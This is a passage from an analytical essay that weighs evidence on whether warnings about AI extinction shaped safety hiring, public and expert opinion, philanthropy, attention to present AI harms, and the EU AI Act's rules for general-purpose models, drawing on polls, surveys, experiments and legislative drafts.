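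The team soon had about 20 people, according to a commenter on McAleese's 2022 count, who attributed the figure to Leike and guessed that the team's predecessor had only 5 to 10. OpenAI therefore probably hired or reassigned some researchers. But it was founded partly out of fear of AI and already had a safety team, so that spring's warnings may have influenced the timing or size of the promise more than the decision to do safety work.

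In May 2024, less than a year after the promise, Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Most of these researchers stayed in the field. Leike went to Anthropic, where he became one of the leaders of its safety research. Between McAleese's two counts, OpenAI's technical safety staff fell from 20 to 15, while Anthropic's rose from 15 to 40. It would therefore be wrong to count the July 2023 announcement as new safety capacity at OpenAI, or to count the closure as a loss of 20 researchers from the field.

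But headcounts don't measure all of the damage. The team was supposed to have a fifth of the computing power that one of the world's richest AI companies had secured, and researchers who left to work elsewhere could not take that computing power with them.

### Safety recruits in capabilities research

Some people who enter the field through safety programmes end up making AI more powerful. In a 2024 survey of its alumni, MATS found three who said they worked on AI capabilities. Two worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a language model acquires most of its general ability, and one of them also did safety work. The third described the work as helping start-ups that would make AI safer. The survey may undercount such people, because it relied on their own descriptions and someone on a company's safety team may also help to improve its products.

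Research meant for safety can have the same effect, whoever does it. Kidd said that "all safety work is capabilities work". His example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce answers people prefer. Researchers developed it partly to make AI do what people want. It also made language models far more useful, and Kidd thinks it helped bring about ChatGPT and the investment that followed. He suspects someone else would soon have developed the method, and says he is undecided about whether the original researchers sped up AI unnecessarily.

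A common defence of safety recruitment is that the safety field is much smaller than capabilities research, so each person matters more to it. If there were 1,100 people in AI safety and 20,000 in capabilities research, a training programme that sent ten people into each would increase safety by 0.9% and capabilities by 0.05%. The figure of 20,000 is invented, because nobody agrees on who counts as a capabilities researcher. In 2022 the writer Benjamin Todd estimated that there were over 100,000, while McAleese thought the number was far lower.

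This defence works if recruits are roughly interchangeable, but it is much weaker if a few of them make discoveries as important as training on human feedback. One such discovery could speed up AI more than hundreds of ordinary hires. Most fellows will never make one, and the companies can now find capabilities researchers without help from safety programmes. The risk was greater in the field's early years, when a handful of people worried about AI founded or joined the laboratories that went on to lead the industry.

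## The 2023 warnings and public and expert opinion

The 2023 warnings about AI reached a far larger audience than those of 2015. Polls since 2023 have found considerable worry that AI could wipe out humanity. There is much less evidence that the warnings caused this worry, or that worried people act on it.

### From GPT-4 to the extinction statement

In an open letter dated 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, released a week earlier, for at least six months. At the start of May, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies most modern AI, announced that he was leaving Google and said he wanted to speak freely about the dangers. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such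 as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as Kestin and Soares recount.

No laboratory paused. The three chief executives had signed the statement, which contained no specific demands, while their companies continued the work covered by the letter's proposed pause. Anthony Aguirre, who organised the letter, said it had more than 30,000 signatures and conceded that the companies had, if anything, "sped up" (Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*). Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI?* (2023) compared the supposed pause to a "firing gun".

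Aguirre counted the year's policy developments as progress, including an American executive order, an international summit in Britain and the EU's AI Act, but the review offers no evidence that the letter caused any of them. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* judged that the organisers had failed to secure a pause but might succeed in the longer term, because the letter "helped normalize expressing deep AI fears". But Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection AI, told Axios that the people who wrote the letter were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade.

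Axios also wrote that voters began to express concern to pollsters after the letter. But in late January 2023, two months before the letter, 55% of Americans polled by Monmouth University (2023) already said they were very or somewhat worried that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race.

### Repeated polls

Monmouth had asked the same question in April 2015, when 44% were worried. The 11-point rise by January 2023 came before the letter and the extinction statement, so neither caused it. The first surge of warnings is not an obvious explanation either, because it came just before the 2015 poll, which should already have reflected any immediate effect. ChatGPT, which was two months old in January 2023, is a more plausible cause. People who had heard a lot about recent AI developments were about as worried as those who had heard little or nothing, which weakens any theory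 that news coverage caused the worry.

The polling company YouGov has the most useful American series for the period after the letter. It asks people how concerned they are that AI might wipe out the human race. In early April 2023, 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The figure was 43% in November (YouGov, 2023) and 36% about a year later, according to MarketingProfs.

AI improved a great deal over those twenty months, so AI progress alone can't explain a ten-point fall in concern. The fall fits better with the idea that worry rises and falls with news coverage. However, YouGov's series starts after the letter, so it can't show whether the letter had raised concern to 46%.

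Concern then rose again, from 37% in March 2025 to 43% at the end of June (YouGov, 2025). The June poll surveyed about 1,100 people, so a six-point change is only slightly larger than chance could produce. If the rise was real, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* did not cause it, because the book was not published until that September.

British polling allows a better comparison of opinion before and after the warnings. YouGov has asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. The share choosing robots or AI rose from 5% in 2016 to 7% in February 2022 and 17% just after the extinction statement, and no other cause on the list gained support in the fifteen months between the last two figures (YouGov (2023)). ChatGPT was released in the same fifteen months, so the whole ten-point rise can't be attributed to the statement. Britons also seem to have changed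 which threats they fear most without becoming more fearful overall, since they were no more likely than a year earlier to expect an extinction event in their lifetime.

Other pollsters have tracked attitudes to AI in general. The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose 14 points between 2022 and 2023 and has hardly changed since, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that the share who think AI does more harm than good fell after 2023 and then rose almost to its earlier level.

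| Question (share agreeing, %) | Before 2023 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried AI could threaten human existence, US (Monmouth University Poll) | 44 (2015) | 55 (January) | – | – | – |
| Concerned AI will end the human race, US (YouGov) | – | 46 (April), 43 (November) | 36 (December) | 37 (March), 43 (June) | – |
| AI among three likeliest causes of extinction, Britain (YouGov) | 5 (2016), 7 (2022) | 17 | – | – | – |
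| More concerned than excited about AI, US (Pew Research Center) | 37 (2021), 38 (2022) | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| AI does more harm than good, US (Gallup) | – | 40 | – | 31 | 39 |

Pew's figures suggest that something in 2023 made Americans lastingly warier of AI, while YouGov's suggest that their fear of extinction partly faded. The pollsters asked about different worries. Pew found that 71% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024, and that alone could make someone gloomy about AI in daily life. In the Monmouth polls, existential worry rose by 11 points between 2015 and 2023, while the share expecting AI to do more harm than good barely changed, from 42% to 41%.

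### September 2026

The third surge of warnings peaked in September 2026, when staff at the leading AI companies joined in. Brumfiel's *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* (2026) reported in the middle of the month that fears of AI wiping out humanity had been surging for a week. New polls soon followed. One was covered in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) and apparently also in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), which said about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. At the end of the month, 73% of respondents in the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) said they were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

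Comparing these figures with YouGov's 43% from June 2025 doesn't establish that concern rose by 20 or 30 points, because the pollsters used different wording and different ways of finding respondents, which can greatly affect results. In Monmouth's telephone poll of January 2023, 61% of Americans over 55 were worried about extinction, compared with 46% of those under 35. In YouGov's online poll less than three months later, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 30% of those over 64. Opinion can't have reversed that quickly, so at least one of the polls probably misrepresented some age groups.

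Quinnipiac repeated one question from its March 2026 poll, about whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September, 53% said more harm, little changed from March. The surge of warnings between the two polls had no visible effect on that opinion.

YouGov's comparison by political outlook gives the clearest sign that worry about AI ending humanity has really risen. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would wipe out humanity. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Another poll that month, reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious.

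Liberals and conservatives had seen the same progress in AI and could read the same warnings, so party politics is the most likely reason liberals were more receptive. People may judge a warning partly by who repeats it and who dismisses it. The warnings may still have contributed to the rise among liberals, but three years of letters, books and resignations produced no net change among conservatives.

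### What "concerned" means

In June 2025, 43% of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race. Two months later, only 16% put AI among the three most likely causes of extinction, compared with 55% for nuclear war (YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). The gap was wider in Britain, where 17% put AI among the three most likely causes in 2023 and 75% were concerned in December 2025 that it could pose a threat to humanity (YouGov).

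These answers are compatible because a person can be concerned about many things but can choose only three from a list. The word "concerned" is also ambiguous. Someone who thinks AI is very unlikely to cause extinction might say "very concerned" because extinction would be terrible, or "not very concerned" because it probably won't happen. Quinnipiac's wording, that AI "could potentially threaten" survival, is even easier to agree with because it covers even a 1% chance.

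Some of the concern seems fairly shallow. In April 2023 YouGov asked about nine possible causes of extinction, and AI came fifth. A quarter of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion, and one in ten were concerned about all nine causes. Fewer people were concerned about human extinction in general (43%) than about extinction through AI (46%), even though the first includes the second. YouGov took this as a sign that naming a cause makes people more likely to express concern. In an October 2025 poll, 61% of Americans thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, but Android Central (2025) reported the poll under a headline about most Americans expecting AI to destroy humanity.

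Asking people for a number avoids the ambiguity of "concerned" but has its own problems. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, reports that Americans' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was around 15%, while the most common answer was about 1%. Few people have practice estimating the probability of something that has never happened, so the 15% should not carry much weight.

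### AI researchers

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who publish at the main AI conferences in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In the first two surveys, the median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%. In the 2023 survey, conducted after the extinction statement, 1,321 researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was again 5%, and the mean was 16.2%.

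So the typical researcher's estimate appears not to have changed through the warnings of spring 2023 and a period of major progress in AI. But the field grew quickly over those years, and unworried newcomers could have hidden a rise among researchers who were there throughout. The median of 5% is lower than the public's 15%, but it is still a high risk.

The difference between the median and the mean shows how divided researchers were. At least half of them gave 5% or less. For the overall mean to reach 16.2%, the upper half must have averaged at least

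2 × 16.2 − 5 = 27.4%.

In April 2026 *Nature* reported on a newer survey in which only about 3% of researchers put existential risk first. This does not by itself show that expert concern has collapsed, because a ranking doesn't measure how probable researchers think each danger is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every researcher gives AI a 90% chance of worsening misinformation, a 60% chance of causing mass unemployment and a 5% chance of killing everyone. If they all ranked these dangers by likelihood, nobody would put extinction first.

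She might instead multiply each probability by the number of people harmed. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people is 400 million expected deaths, so extinction could easily rank first. We can't tell from a ranking which method she used. The 3% figure is evidence against any claim that most AI researchers regard extinction as the field's most pressing problem, and critics of the warnings are right to say so. But it doesn't refute the estimates that Grace and colleagues collected, and it can't show whether those estimates have changed since 2023.

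### Experiments on belief

Polls repeated over several years can't separate the effect of the warnings on public opinion from the effect of AI progress. Experiments can isolate the effect of warnings, but usually track it for only minutes or hours. In large randomised experiments, Hoes and Gilardi found that people who read about catastrophic risks from AI became more concerned about them. This is good evidence that warnings can change what people say they believe, at least soon after they read them.

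The survey at Soares's Harvard talk had no control group, but it suggests that people who knew less about the subject changed their minds more. The average estimate of existential risk rose by about six points. Among the 15 people who said they had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates, none lowered them, and the mean rose by 12 points. The mean rose by 3 points among the 32 who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

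This pattern is plausible, since an argument can surprise a person only once. If it holds more widely, each new wave of warnings will change fewer minds as more people learn the argument. But Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event, and people whose views had just changed may have remembered knowing less than they did. Nobody surveyed the audience again weeks later, so the study doesn't show whether the change lasted.

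A briefer warning had little effect. In April 2023 YouGov randomly gave respondents one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause in some AI development. Support was 57% when the question did not mention the letter, 61% when it cited the letter and its talk of "profound risks", and 60% when it added the critics' reply. With roughly 330 people per version, these differences could easily be due to chance. Many respondents had probably heard of the letter already, so the poll tested the effect of a reminder more than the effect of the letter itself.

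### From belief to action

Large majorities support safety rules when a pollster suggests them. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 86% of Americans said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Respondents gave up nothing by answering this way, and their answers don't show what they would sacrifice to get such rules.

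Asking voters to choose between issues is a harder test of their concern about AI. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in late May and early June 2026. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

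| Share of all voters (%) | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think extinction from AI likely | 2 | 25 | 27 |
| Do not say it is likely | 4 | 69 | 73 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

About 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely (2 out of 27) put AI in their top two issues, compared with about 5% of other voters (4 out of 73). Rounding could account for the whole difference. Voters who believed AI would probably wipe out humanity therefore seem to have been hardly more likely than others to treat it as an important issue.

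Some of these voters may think politicians can do nothing about the danger, or may not have considered the question before the pollster asked it. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then shift quickly. He compares this with abortion, where polls gave little warning of how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans in 2022. The poll also predates the September 2026 warnings, which may have made AI more important to some voters.

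Campaigners have tested which messages might get people to sign a petition or contact a representative. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

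In its simplest form, the score for a message in this kind of test is

(B − W) / N,

where N is how often the message appeared (about 3,500 times here), B is how often people chose it as the most compelling, and W is how often they chose it as the least. Every question produces one best choice and one worst choice, so the scores of all the messages together must balance out at about zero. Some theme has to come last even if all six would move people to act. The result shows that existential risk was less persuasive than the alternatives, and it leaves open whether an extinction message is better than no message at all.

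The test also recorded preferences, not whether people signed petitions or wrote letters. Even the winning theme, the threat to people's own jobs, may not lead them to act politically, because in focus groups they seldom connected that threat with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, and the result supports its strategy of engaging the public through concrete harms such as job loss.

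Their search data support the same conclusion, however. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the British summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that people in AI safety, themselves included, were "moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger", and suggest that such people are unusual. If one American in a thousand would change career or give away a fortune after hearing that AI might kill everyone, the sample of a thousand would include about one such person, and the theme could still come last on average. A campaign that needs millions of voters should probably talk about jobs and children, but the donors and founders who responded to the warnings of 2014 and 2015 were not typical of the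 public.

The warnings could still affect law despite public indifference. Trippenbach and colleagues note that when voters rank an issue low, elites and institutions largely determine policy on it. They fear that this favours the technology lobby, but it also gives scientists an opening to persuade officials directly. Soon after the extinction statement, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that the government was "looking very carefully at this", although only one in six Britons at the time placed AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction.

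## Whether extinction warnings draw attention from present harms

In 2023, many people who worked on bias, fraud and surveillance were dismayed by how readily politicians talked about extinction. According to the distraction hypothesis, talk of extinction was taking attention and money needed to address these present harms. Erich Grunewald's *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI* (2023) collected nine versions of this complaint from that summer and autumn.

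Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, said that a "fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" was hijacking attention from the problem regulation needed to solve. Deborah Raji, who studies AI auditing, said that the "sci-fi narrative" distracted from "tractable areas that we could start working on today". Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, objected that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

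In June, a *Nature* editorial added that talk of doomsday suited technology companies and "hinders effective regulation of the societal harms AI is causing right now". But at least one large technology company apparently saw little advantage in such talk, since one of the nine complaints came from Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, who did not want speculative predictions to crowd out "proximate challenges".

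### How the diversion might work

Most critics did not explain how extinction warnings would divert attention from present harms. One exception was *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine *Noema* by four AI researchers, including Richards and Agüera y Arcas. They argued that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many risks, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a subject that a few prominent people raise can quickly take up everyone else's attention. They expected the neglected issues to include privacy, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on workers, as well as problems outside AI such as climate change.

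They also conceded that talk of rogue superintelligence could draw policymakers' attention to AI safety in general. If it does, present harms could get a smaller share of the attention paid to AI but more attention in total. Let T be all the attention that people pay to AI and s the share that goes to extinction. Present harms then receive

P = (1 − s)T.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that total attention to AI risks doubles from 100 to 200 while the share going to extinction rises from 10% to 40%. Attention to present harms rises from 90 to 120, even though its share falls from 90% to 60%. Whether the warnings helped depends on why total attention doubled. If they caused the doubling, they increased attention to present harms by 30. If ChatGPT would have doubled total attention anyway, and extinction's share would have stayed at 10% without the warnings, present harms would have received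 180, so the warnings reduced attention to them by 60.

Another version of the hypothesis is that extinction talk distracts from present harms by creating hype and investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both.

The dispute also depends on how likely AI is to cause extinction. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a *Nature* editorial, quotes the editorial's call for "serious discussion about actual risks", which implies that extinction is not one. Richards and colleagues compare it to an asteroid strike, which is possible but too unlikely to be a global priority. Anyone who accepts the 5% chance that the median AI researcher gave in surveys would think it worth diverting some attention to the risk. Grunewald suspects that this disagreement is behind most of the quarrel about distraction, and that evidence about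 attention won't settle it.

### Three experiments on individuals

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments testing whether extinction warnings make individuals care less about present harms. The experiments ran between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterwards.

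Hoes and Gilardi had some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT was used to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the groups' reading would differ in subject but not in how alarming the prose was. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened.

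The table shows the main effects of reading the extinction headlines. The adjusted p-value is roughly the probability of seeing an effect at least that large if the headlines did nothing, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1–5) | First | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
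| | Third | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made existential risks seem more credible. The only sign of distraction is a fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of present harms in the second experiment, which the larger third experiment did not reproduce. The third experiment's unadjusted p-value (0.45) implies a true effect between about −0.2 and +0.4, which makes such a large fall unlikely. In the first experiment, reading about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing present harms, though this effect was weaker in the third.

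Concern about present harms was also high to begin with. Participants rated these harms as more likely than existential risks, and AI as more capable of causing them. They rated the impact of the two about equally, so Hoes and Gilardi's statement that people are "much more concerned" about present harms refers to likelihood, not severity.

This is good evidence against the idea that frightened readers forget about bias and job losses. But participants could give both dangers the highest rating, whereas editors, legislatures and foundations have to divide limited space, time and money between them. The exposure was also brief, and the control group had lived through the real headlines of 2023. Months of coverage might affect people differently, especially those whose job is to decide what to cover or fund.

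The first two experiments also asked people to rank risks, which is closer to a real choice, but the published article focuses on the ratings. Hoes's own summary is more careful than the article's title. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she said that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise treats the effect on institutions as an open question.

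### What people searched for

Grunewald examined Google searches since the start of 2022 for signs that extinction warnings draw attention from present harms. He works in AI governance and describes himself as closer to the people worried about existential risk than to those focused on present harms.

His causal model assumes that general interest in AI drives interest both in extinction and in present harms, and that interest in extinction may also affect interest in present harms directly. In its simplest form this is

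Yₜ = βXₜ + γAₜ + eₜ

where Yₜ is search interest in a topic such as algorithmic bias at time t, Xₜ is interest in existential risk from AI, Aₜ is interest in AI generally, and eₜ is everything else. A negative β would mean distraction. β measures a causal effect only if the model leaves out no confounder, and Grunewald admits that it probably does.

Grunewald ran the analysis for fourteen topics, people and organisations. For ten of them, the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Of the other four estimates, two were negative and two were positive. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a typical fluctuation), interest in copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations and interest in "AI ethics" by 0.1, while interest in the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 and interest in the linguist Emily Bender by 0.4. In his summary, Grunewald mentions copyright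 as the only possible exception among present harms, but his figures also show a small fall for "AI ethics".

These effects are modest. A rise of 0.3 standard deviations would move a topic from an average week to one with more searches than about 62% of weeks. Other influences were evidently much stronger. Searches for copyright and "AI ethics" both rose by at least a full standard deviation after the spring of 2023, even though the estimated effects on them were negative, and searches for Bender fell slightly even though the estimated effect was positive. Copyright is also a poor measure, since many people who search for it have no interest in AI.

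The model also gives some odd estimates, including that interest in existential risk raised searches for Bender four times as much as searches for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had called in *Time* that March for AI development to be shut down. One possible reason is that journalists covering the warnings wanted a critic to quote. Bender was an obvious choice because she and Alex Hanna had dismissed rogue machines as a "fantasy" in *Scientific American*. Whittaker and Bender also had sudden jumps in Twitter followers around that time. If this explanation is right, the warnings made their critics better known without necessarily making people care about biased software.

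There may also have been little public attention to divert, because Trippenbach and colleagues found few searches for "AI extinction". Measuring searches in standard deviations hides how few there were, because a small rise from almost nothing can still be many standard deviations.

### Grants for work on present harms

Foundations have to choose between causes, so their grants are a stricter test than ratings or searches. Grunewald listed grants to three organisations from the Ford Foundation and the MacArthur Foundation, two major funders of work on present harms. The table adds up these grants by the year the foundations made them. Most cover several years.

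| Recipient ($ million) | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 1.83 |
| AI for the People | – | – | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) | – | – | 2.00 | 1.10 |
| Total | 0.21 | 0.20 | 3.07 | 3.28 |

Funding did not collapse, but it did not clearly grow. The Algorithmic Justice League received much more in 2023 than in 2021, while the other two received less. DAIR's total fell because the list includes no new MacArthur grant to it in 2023. Ford gave DAIR slightly more than before, and for two years instead of three. Ford made its two 2023 grants in August, after the spring's warnings, but MacArthur may have made its grants earlier in the year. Foundations also take months to change course, so a table that ends in 2023 would show only a very quick diversion of funding.

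A much larger sum followed on 1 November 2023, when the Ford Foundation announced that ten philanthropies were contributing more than $200 million to reduce AI's harms and promote its responsible use. It is unclear how much was new. According to Open Society Foundations' *Open Society and Other Funders Launch New Initiative*, the same ten funders "collectively have $200 million invested in this field", which suggests the figure included earlier grants.

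The timing of a $200 million pledge by foundations for ethical AI use is some evidence against the distraction hypothesis. According to Devex's *Major foundations form $200M funding coalition for ethical AI use*, the pledge was one of several initiatives that US Vice President Kamala Harris announced at the British AI Safety Summit, which was largely about catastrophic risks. The summit gave Harris an audience for work on present harms, although the foundations had been funding that work for years and might have made the pledge anyway.

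In October 2025 the MacArthur Foundation and nine others launched Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme. Six of the ten had also joined the 2023 pledge, so adding the two sums may count some money twice. The founders said they were responding to AI's spread through work, education and the arts, and to the power a few companies hold over it. They did not give the debate about extinction as a reason.

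Humanity AI's shared fund has given out money more slowly than the headline figure suggests, though members also make their own grants. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) lists the first awards, including $500,000 each for DAIR and the AI Now Institute. That total includes $10 million for an open competition, which Humanity AI (2026) announced again that September when applications opened. The OpenAI Foundation has given away more, but for a different purpose. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes $50 million for 163 nonprofits, mostly to help them explore uses of AI, after a $50 million fund the year before.

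Humanity AI, which funds work on present harms, has pledged an average of $100 million a year. The main funders of AI safety expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. Other funders also support work on present harms, and nobody seems to have published a full count, but the share of funding going to extinction risk has probably grown.

However, the largest safety funders are not among the foundations behind either pledge. If Coefficient Giving had not long worried about AI catastrophe, it would more likely have spent its AI safety money on pandemics or global health than on algorithmic bias. If the warnings diverted philanthropic money, more of it probably came from causes outside AI than from work on present harms.

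### Where the two concerns compete

Competition for attention is easier to find when agenda space is limited. At the British summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The fourth covered democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality together. The organisers said they did not mean to minimise bias, misinformation or job losses, which they thought existing international processes and national governments could handle better. That division of labour is reasonable if those other bodies do the work. Still, the summit's discussions among ministers and company heads were mostly about catastrophe, which left less time for present harms.

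An executive order has room to address many issues, and the one President Joe Biden issued a few days before the summit covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement as well as more catastrophic risks. Donald Trump later revoked it. Buolamwini called the order "quite comprehensive". Grunewald found critics who thought it would be hard to enforce or paid too little attention to data, but none who said it neglected present harms. Members of Congress also introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference, although introducing a bill takes little effort.

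The order is therefore decent evidence that extinction warnings did not push present harms out of American policy in 2023. It can't show whether officials would have written stronger rules on bias if they had spent less time on catastrophe. The House of Lords sided with the critics, warning that exaggerated fears about human existence must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

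Some rules address both present harms and extinction risk, so people who disagree about extinction can still support them. In an August 2023 Time article, Brauner and Chan recommended independent audits of AI companies, because audits had already exposed bias in facial recognition and might also catch a system that was escaping human control. Müller and Spielkamp write in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that their organisation, AlgorithmWatch, takes long-term risks seriously, but they criticise both utopian and apocalyptic talk for avoiding questions of responsibility.

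The conflict is sharper over whether companies should be allowed to publish their models for anyone to download. Richards and colleagues accept that limits on publication make sense if the goal is to prevent an AI from escaping human control. But the same limits could make AI systems harder for outsiders to inspect and help a few companies dominate the market. More money or committee time would not remove this conflict, because the two sides want opposite rules.

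## The European Union's rules for general-purpose models

The European Union had already spent two years writing a law on AI when campaigners were arguing in 2023 over extinction and present harms. The AI Act, passed in 2024, puts duties on the developers of general-purpose models such as GPT-4, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. Developers of the most capable models have extra duties, and one of the Act's recitals (explanatory paragraphs before the legal articles) mentions problems of controlling AI. This appears to be a clear example of risk warnings becoming law.

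The Act's many drafts make it possible to check whether a provision predates the pause letter. The European Commission proposes EU laws. The Council, which represents national governments, and the elected European Parliament each amend the proposal, and negotiators then settle a joint text. Anything in a draft from before 22 March 2023 can't have come from the letter, although earlier warnings could have influenced it.

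### Before ChatGPT

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 put strict duties on particular "high-risk" uses of AI, such as identifying people biometrically or running critical infrastructure. A system with no particular purpose didn't fit this scheme. Coulter and Mukherjee found one use of "chatbot" in the proposal's 108 pages (*Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI*).

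Governments noticed the gap within months. The Council of the EU's November 2021 progress report, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), describes a new title on general-purpose AI. The concern was that one company might build another's general-purpose system into a high-risk product, leaving the original developer with little influence over whether the product complied with the law. Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, sided with the developers. Under its draft of 29 November, also published by the Council, selling a general-purpose system would not trigger any of the Act's requirements.

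France took over the chair and deleted the exemption in its May 2022 draft, reproduced in Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022). The draft also gave developers some duties if customers might put their systems to high-risk uses. France justified this as "a fair sharing of responsibilities along the AI value chain", meaning the companies between the developer and the final user. The draft's examples of general-purpose AI were image and speech recognition, which people worried about extinction don't usually have in mind.

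National ambassadors unanimously backed a later version on 18 November 2022 (Council of the EU, 2022), twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Under that version, some of the high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems, but only after the Commission had consulted, studied the likely impact and passed further rules.

EU governments had agreed to regulate general-purpose AI before ChatGPT existed, and their stated reasons did not include catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute had been lobbying in Brussels since 2021 for the AI Act to cover these systems, so people worried about existential risk may have had some influence in private, though more through lobbying than through public warnings.

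### Between ChatGPT and the pause letter

Parliament was slower. In February 2023, more than two months after ChatGPT's release, Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members leading its work on the Act, said generative AI was "not going to be covered" in depth. He told Reuters he was "more afraid of Big Brother" than of "the Terminator".

By 14 March, Tudorache and his co-leader, Brando Benifei, had changed course. They proposed that outside auditors check the performance, predictability and safety of general-purpose systems, and how well people could understand how they work. Developers would also have to document any risks they could not reduce, according to *Regulators are coming for OpenAI—but slowly* (Meyer, 2023). The law firm Akin Gump says the proposal also covered data and risk management.

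The pause letter came eight days later, so it can't have caused this proposal, which already contained much of what Parliament later adopted. The best explanation for the change is ChatGPT's popularity. The chatbot had become the fastest-growing app in history, and Thierry Breton, the EU's industry chief, was among those calling for regulation of services like it. GPT-4 is a less likely cause, because OpenAI released it on the same day Tudorache and Benifei presented their proposal.

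### Parliament's answer to the letter

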